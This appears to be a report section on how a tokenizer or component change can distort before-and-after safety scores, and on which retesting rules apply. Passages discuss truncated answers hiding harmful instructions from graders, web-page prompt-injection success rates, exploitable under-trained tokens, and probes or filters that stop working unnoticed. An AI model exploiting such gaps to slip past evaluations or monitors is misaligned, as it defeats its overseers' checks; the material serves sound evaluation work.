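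## Are safety scores from before and after a change comparable?

Developers usually check a changed model by repeating the old tests and comparing the scores. Even with identical prompts, a new tokenizer may change how much text the test allows or how its software computes the score. If refusal really has weakened, the cause may be a change in training rather than the new component.

### Limits set in tokens

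Many tests limit a model to a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic says the new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. At that ratio, a limit of 100,000 tokens holds as much text as about 74,000 tokens did before.

This matters most in long agent tasks. In one search test for Opus 4.6, Anthropic compacted the agent's context, shortening the record of its work so far, whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, and stopped the agent at 3 million tokens in total. If the same text took 1.35 times as many tokens, those limits would hold only as much text as 37,000 and 2.2 million tokens did before. The agent could do worse simply because it loses details more often and has less room to work.

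In a test of dangerous capabilities, this error understates the risk, because a tighter limit makes the model look less capable than it is. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), an unofficial Chinese translation, reports one such test. Each model had a million tokens and two hours of tool use to predict how well RNA sequences function and to design better ones. Opus 4.7 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 at prediction and slightly worse at design. At the 1.35 ratio, Opus 4.7's million tokens would hold only as much text as 740,000 did for Opus 4.6, but this could have lowered the design score only if some attempts came close to the limit. The ratio for strings of RNA letters and tables of measurements may also differ considerably from the ratio for prose.

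Limits on answer length can distort refusal tests in the same way. Suppose a test cuts off every answer after 512 tokens, and 512 tokens from the new tokenizer hold only as much text as about 380 did before. If a model opens with a long disclaimer and then gives harmful instructions, the judge may now see only the disclaimer, and measured attack success falls although the model is no safer.

A developer can convert a token limit for a new tokenizer by encoding old transcripts of the same test with both tokenizers and multiplying the limit by the ratio of new to old token counts. This corrects for differences in how the tokenizers split text, but not for a model that writes more, as Opus 4.7 does when it thinks longer at high effort. Counting the attempts that ended at the limit shows whether the limit mattered. The published description of the limit also has to be correct. Anthropic corrected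 the Opus 4.8 system card six days after its release because it had given "a 1M token limit" for a multi-agent test that had no limit.

### Average probability per token

Some tests use the probability that a model assigns to a text, usually measured as the average loss per token or its exponential, perplexity. Neither measure is comparable across tokenizers, because shorter tokens each contain less of the text and so are easier to predict.

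Dividing by bytes solves this, since the text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer one uses. For a text of $T$ tokens and $B$ bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i})}{B} = \frac{L}{b \ln 2},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token in nats and $b = B/T$ is the average number of bytes per token.

Suppose the old model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token with 4.4 bytes per token, and the new one has 1.5 nats with 3.3 bytes. Then

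$$\frac{2.0}{4.4 \times 0.693} = \frac{1.5}{3.3 \times 0.693} \approx 0.66.$$

The two models predict the text equally well, although perplexity appears to have improved from 7.4 to 4.5.

In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) uses bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers and calls it "a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity". The formula counts only the canonical tokenization of a text, but Chirkova and colleagues found that including the others usually changes the total very little. Bits per byte works for comparing two models on the same text, but not for comparing languages, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and usually three for a Chinese character.

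Some defenses also depend on perplexity. For example, a developer can catch many adversarial suffixes by rejecting prompts whose perplexity is above a fixed cutoff. If perplexity is measured per token, the developer has to recalibrate the cutoff for the new tokenizer.

### Multiple-choice answers

Tests of hazardous knowledge are often multiple-choice. The testing software may end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, without having the model write an answer.

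In many vocabularies, "A" and " A" (with a leading space) are different tokens. If the model would normally continue with " A" but the scoring software looks up "A", the software compares four answer tokens that all have very low probabilities, and the most probable of them may not match the answer the model would give. Software that looked up the right tokens for the old vocabulary may look up the wrong ones for the new. The developer might then conclude that the new model lacks dangerous knowledge that it has. To catch this error, the developer can add up the probabilities of the four letters. If they total only a few percent, the software is probably looking up the wrong tokens.

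Other tests compare the full text of each option and divide its log-probability by its number of tokens, so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. Here a new tokenizer can change the chosen answer even if every probability stays the same:

| Option | Log-probability | Old tokens | Old score | New tokens | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6.0 | 3 | −2.0 | 3 | −2.0 |
| Second | −8.4 | 4 | −2.1 | 6 | −1.4 |

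Changing the tokenizer switches the winner from the first option to the second only because the new tokenizer splits the second option's text into more tokens. Dividing each option's score by its length in bytes instead of tokens would give the same winner both times.

In practice, the probabilities change too. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025) in which giving a piece of text its own token made it up to 17 times as probable as when it took two tokens. A new vocabulary could therefore make an answer option more probable just because its key word is a single token. This changes the model's answer only if the options were already close in probability.

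Some score differences reflect real changes in ability and should stay in the score. Meister also cites Singh and Strouse, who found that splitting digits differently changed mathematics accuracy by about 20 percent, which is a real change in how well the model does arithmetic. Letting the model write its answer and then reading the letter from the text removes most of the scoring errors while leaving real changes visible.

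### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the old model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and the new one refuses 98 percent. This looks like a small change, but the new model complies twice as often. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall with a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level, a developer who uses separate prompts for each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

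prompts per model. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 is the value for the 5 percent level and 0.84 the value for an 80 percent chance. A fall to 98.5 percent would take about 7,700. With only the 159 HarmBench requests that Arditi and colleagues used, refusal would have to fall to about 93 percent before the test could detect it as reliably.

Small tests can't rule out small changes either. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate requests about elections (0.33 percent), while Haiku 4.5 refused none. The difference is within the margin of error. Even zero refusals in 300 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1 percent.

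Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and with separate sets one model may get more of the hard ones by chance. With the same set, the measured change in refusal depends only on the prompts that one model refuses and the other doesn't. If the old model alone refuses 1.2 percent of them and the new model alone refuses 0.2 percent, refusal has again fallen by one point, but about 1,100 prompts are enough. The developer would expect the old model alone to refuse about 13 of these and the new model alone to refuse about 2. If the models' failures were unrelated, the developer would again need about 2,300 prompts.

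The Opus 4.7 card describes a very small test in which Anthropic ran an automated attacker on the same 14 computer-use scenarios with and without extra safeguards. With thinking turned on, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in one scenario (7.14 percent) without the safeguards and in two (14.29 percent) with them. Anthropic checked this difference with a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two results within random pairs and counts how often a gap at least as large appears. This happened about half the time, so the test gives no reason to think that the safeguards made attacks more likely to succeed.

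Another test used 61 malicious coding requests and ran each 10 times. A model's answers to the same request tend to be similar, so these 610 answers give less information than answers to 610 different requests would.

A very large test has the opposite problem of detecting differences too small to matter. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplemented about 6,000 handwritten prompts with 140,000 generated ones, half of them harmful. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.18 percent of the harmful generated prompts, and Opus 4.5 to 99.28 percent. The gap was statistically significant, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the answers. It later concluded that the generated prompts added little information to the smaller set, because models quickly scored near the maximum on them too.

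### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, so comparing its safety scores with those of Opus 4.6 seems like a natural way to test the effect of such a change. The table gives the main published scores, in percent.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.64 | 97.43 | No |
| Same, harder prompts in English | 99.19 | 99.05 | Yes |
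| Over-refusal, seven languages | 0.71 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Over-refusal, English | 0.39 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 81.94 | 91.15 | Yes |

The scores in the first row come from different system cards, and the test changed between them, so the apparent increase in harmful responses, to about seven times the earlier rate, may partly reflect the new test. The Opus 4.6 score is from February 2026, and the Opus 4.7 score is from May, when Anthropic retested that model for comparison with Opus 4.8. By then Anthropic had replaced the model that grades the answers, Claude Sonnet 4, with Opus 4.6. The new grader gives more scores in the middle of the scale, so it catches moderate violations that the old one might have passed as harmless. Testing more prompts would not correct for this difference in grading.

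A change of grader can affect a safety score far more than a change of model. In its own system card, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 82 percent of the time in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the Opus 4.8 card, the same model scored 44 percent without a system prompt and 72 percent with the one used on Claude's website. Between the two cards, Anthropic had replaced both the grader and the model that plays the user, and the new simulated user was more persuasive. The margins of error were wide, at 11 to 14 points.

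The two models were given the same test of harder English prompts, and the difference between their scores is within the margin of error. But the test left out illegal drugs, the topic on which Opus 4.7 did worst. Anthropic acknowledged in its release announcement that the model was modestly weaker on this topic and tended to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice on controlled substances. The similar scores are therefore good evidence only for the topics the test covered.

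Over-refusal fell by much more than the margins of error, and it fell in all seven languages. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the ordinary refusal tests "sanity" checks, meaning that they are for catching serious problems before release. Both models pass them easily, so a general collapse of refusal in Opus 4.7 is very unlikely.

Anthropic also tested both models on the same malicious coding requests. It found that Opus 4.7 improved mainly on 12 harder requests, which earlier models had handled badly.

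The comparison is less fair in a test of instructions planted on web pages. With thinking on and no extra safeguards, attacks worked in 80.41 percent of scenarios for Opus 4.6 and 4.05 percent for Opus 4.7. Professional red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.6, so selection probably accounts for part of the gap, as with the Gemini models in the competition reruns.

Even the fair comparisons can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because Anthropic also changed the training. For example, Opus 4.7 more often takes a user's stated purpose at face value, which could explain both fewer needless refusals and more detailed advice about drugs. A tokenizer effect is still possible, since drug names are the sort of rare words that tokenizers often split differently. But the reported weakness is giving too much detail, which looks more like a result of training.

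Published scores are also a poor way to detect damage, because developers test a model repeatedly and fix the problems they find. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless requests, traced the problem to prompts with images, and reduced it in later training. If the new tokenizer had made an early version of Opus 4.7 less likely to refuse harmful requests, Anthropic would probably have noticed and trained the model further, and the final scores could be the same as they are now.

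### An experiment that would isolate the tokenizer

A researcher could measure the tokenizer's effect with two models that differ in nothing else:

1. Pretrain both on the same text, with the same architecture and settings. If one tokenizer produces 30 percent more tokens, the models can't have both the same text and the same amount of computing, so the researcher should ideally run the comparison both ways.
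2. Give both the same safety training, stored as text and encoded with each model's own tokenizer.
3. Repeat the safety training several times with different random seeds. A large set of prompts reduces the chance error from the choice of prompts, but not from the training run. The gap between tokenizers has to be clearly larger than the gap between runs.
4. Test every model on the same harmful and harmless prompts, with limits set in bytes, and search for new attacks on each with equal effort.

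Researchers have already done the first step, which takes the most computing. Meister pretrained models that differ only in how their tokenizers were built, and cites Altıntaş and colleagues (2026), who released fourteen models that are identical except for their tokenizers. Giving such models the same safety training would take much less work than starting from scratch, but the results might not hold for much larger commercial models.

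Meister built these models to check *TokEval*, a suite that measures how much a tokenizer compresses text, how evenly it treats different languages, and whether it splits numbers and program code in sensible places. None of the listed measurements covers refusal, over-refusal or attacks, and none could do so directly, because they use only the tokenizer and a sample of text, without a language model.

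In Meister's experiments, some of these measurements predicted how well the trained models performed. Measures of how evenly and predictably tokens occur had absolute correlations of up to 0.80 with bits per byte, and measures of how a tokenizer handles digits and line breaks were related to task accuracy. A similar study of refusal rates might help developers identify, before training a model, which tokenizers need closer safety testing.

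Two of the suite's basic checks are already useful for safety work. One tests whether decoding the tokens reproduces the original text exactly. If it doesn't, a model with the new tokenizer isn't receiving the same test prompts as the old one. The other looks for vocabulary entries that ordinary encoding can never produce. These tokens are likely to be under-trained, and an attacker who can submit token IDs directly could still use them.

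## What retesting do developers and rules require after such a change?

Anthropic's safety policy, the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier models tie new safety assessments to gains in capability, the passage of time, a new release, or the developer's judgment that a model has changed enough. None of them lists a new tokenizer, encoder or token mixer as a trigger. They could therefore miss a case where a developer transplants a new tokenizer into a model already on the market, and the model knows as much as before but refuses fewer harmful requests. The extra training could use less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget, as in the Bolmo conversion.

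### The compute and time rule of 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. In August 2025 it required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), on Claude Opus 4.1, a model could meet this standard either by having at least four times the effective compute or by accumulating six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out its capabilities.

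Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so three times the computing with methods three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. A new tokenizer or token mixer therefore mattered only for the efficiency it added. If the transplant in the example made the model 1.3 times as efficient, its effective compute would rise by a factor of about 1.3 (1.01 × 1.3), far short of 4.

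Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic still ran automated capability tests and a shortened set of its usual safety tests. The share of harmful requests that received harmless responses rose from 97.27 percent for Opus 4 to 98.76 percent for Opus 4.1, and over-refusal stayed close to zero. Anthropic checked alignment only lightly because it expected the two models to behave alike, but it found that cooperation with egregious misuse had fallen by about a quarter. This was an improvement, but it shows that an update too small to require new tests under the policy can still change safety behavior noticeably.

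### Anthropic's policy since July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no compute multiple. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. The transplanted model in the example would not meet that standard, so Anthropic might not cover its risks until the next Risk Report.

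Another commitment in the policy could apply sooner to a component change. When Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. If a new tokenizer disabled an activation probe described in the last report, Anthropic would normally have to disclose this even if the model was no more capable than before, though it could do so only if someone noticed that the probe had stopped working.

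In practice, the release of a new model matters more than either commitment. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release and reports results from the final version of the model unless it specifies otherwise. Developers often introduce a new tokenizer with a new model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, so the usual refusal tests cover it. Anthropic may skip some expensive tests for models that don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A change is much easier to miss when a developer replaces a component after release without announcing a new model.

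### Reusing evidence under the EU code

Developers can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies to the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers who sign the code agree to do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

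The code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must normally have been through the full process already, with an acceptable result. The developer then has to establish three things about the new model for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to that risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
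3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report for the EU's AI Office. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about a draft of the code, says the rule is meant to ensure that a developer that has demonstrated the safety of Opus should have little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku if those models have similar mitigations.

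These conditions mention architecture only for the reference model. The developer needs "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics such as relevant architectural details", which the code assumes developers have for their own models. The two models don't need the same architecture, so one could have a different tokenizer, image encoder or token mixer from the other and still qualify.

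This is a weakness for component changes because the benchmarks in the second condition measure capability. In some of Singh and colleagues' transplants, instruction following collapsed while knowledge barely changed. A model whose refusals had collapsed in the same way would easily pass the second condition. Token limits in the benchmarks could also help it pass by understating its capability.

The third condition should stop such a model, since a weaker tendency to refuse is a change in propensities. However, a developer who hasn't tested refusal may not know that it has weakened. It is also debatable whether the change was foreseeable, because the published transplant experiments found damage to trained behavior but didn't measure refusal.

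The code has similar gaps for models already on the market. A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in capabilities or propensities, which further post-training might cause. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a full assessment before releasing the change. For a new tokenizer, this requirement applies only once the developer has such grounds.

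A developer can close this gap itself, because its report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for safety would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. A developer whose case depends on activation probes could list replacing the tokenizer or token mixer as such a condition. It could also list replacing the image encoder if the case depends on refusal tests with pictures.

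### Substantially modified models in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined in the law as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

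SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its published framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified and needs a new report. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, so a developer could count any change of tokenizer, or only gains in capability. The developer must also comply with its framework, so a rule that changing a particular component requires a new report would be binding once the developer had adopted it.

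Where SB 53 applies to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, their frameworks have to explain what counts as a substantial modification. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists an April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both versions are older than the law, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025.

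Compute is a poor guide to whether a component change matters. SB 53 counts the computing for later modifications toward a model's total, but converting a model may add almost nothing. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, converting Olmo 3 7B to bytes took about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (49 \times 10^9) \approx 2 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, or roughly one fifty-thousandth of the law's threshold. Yet the conversion replaced the model's whole vocabulary.

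The required report might not show a component change either. It has to list the languages a model supports and the kinds of output it produces. Adding an image encoder changes the inputs a model accepts, so a chat model's entries could stay the same.

### Carrying protections from one model to the next

Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, has the same safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, rather than the broader ones on Opus 5.5, which also restrict some biology research. In its summary of the model's safety tests, Anthropic bases this decision on capability. It treats Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the model needs automated filters that block such requests. For new weapons, Anthropic estimates that the model's abilities are similar to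 or below those of Opus 5 and well below those of Opus 5.5.

Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, got the same protections after even less testing. Anthropic ran only automated tests of the model's abilities in this area, omitting tests with human experts and participants, because the model is not at the frontier.

This reasoning is sound for deciding how much protection a model needs, because that depends on what the model could help someone do. It doesn't establish that the old filters work equally well on the new model. That depends largely on whether the filters read text or the model's activations, which Anthropic doesn't specify in the summary.

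Anthropic tests behavior again for each model. On a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 7.1 percent of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent against Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 did slightly better on harmful coding requests, refusing 84.3 percent to Opus 5.5's 81.0 percent. A ranking by capability would not have predicted both results, so each model needs its own tests.

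People outside Anthropic would have trouble telling whether a component had changed between Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The architecture and training entry in Anthropic's summary of each model describes only pretraining and post-training in general terms, and doesn't mention the tokenizer, image encoder or attention. Regulators may learn more, because the EU code requires a developer's report to the AI Office to describe a model's architecture at a high level and explain how it differs from the developer's other models.

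### Should a component change trigger new tests?

The main argument for a component trigger is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. The developer knows it has replaced the tokenizer, but can't know whether refusal has weakened until it runs a test. Capability triggers are also poorly suited to catching this kind of damage. For example, a blank picture made LLaVA 7B far less safe but no more capable.

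The argument against frequent retesting is that it can leave developers less time to improve their tests. Anthropic's policy originally called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, but the company found that this led teams to focus on running tests often instead of making them more thorough and improving the methods. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company then lengthened the interval to six months. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a developer that changed a component every month and ran a full assessment each time would be testing almost constantly.

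Full retesting may also add little. If a developer already tests the final version of every new model, separate tests for a new tokenizer would only repeat that work. An uplift trial is particularly unlikely to give a different result after a tokenizer change that leaves the model's knowledge intact.

These objections are strong against a full assessment after every change, but much weaker against a short one. A developer could run its standard refusal and over-refusal tests, with pictures if the encoder had changed, and check that its probes and filters still work. The EU code already asks developers to run "lighter-touch" automated evaluations at trigger points they choose, and to look more closely if the results call for it. Its examples of trigger points include time, training compute and stages of development, but not component changes. A developer could add the replacement of a tokenizer,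 encoder or token mixer to its own list.

The developer would still have to decide which engineering changes belong on that list. Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply when two software options were off, even though its weights and components were the same. A trigger limited to named components would not have covered that change, but one that included every software setting would require retesting so often that even a short test could become a burden.
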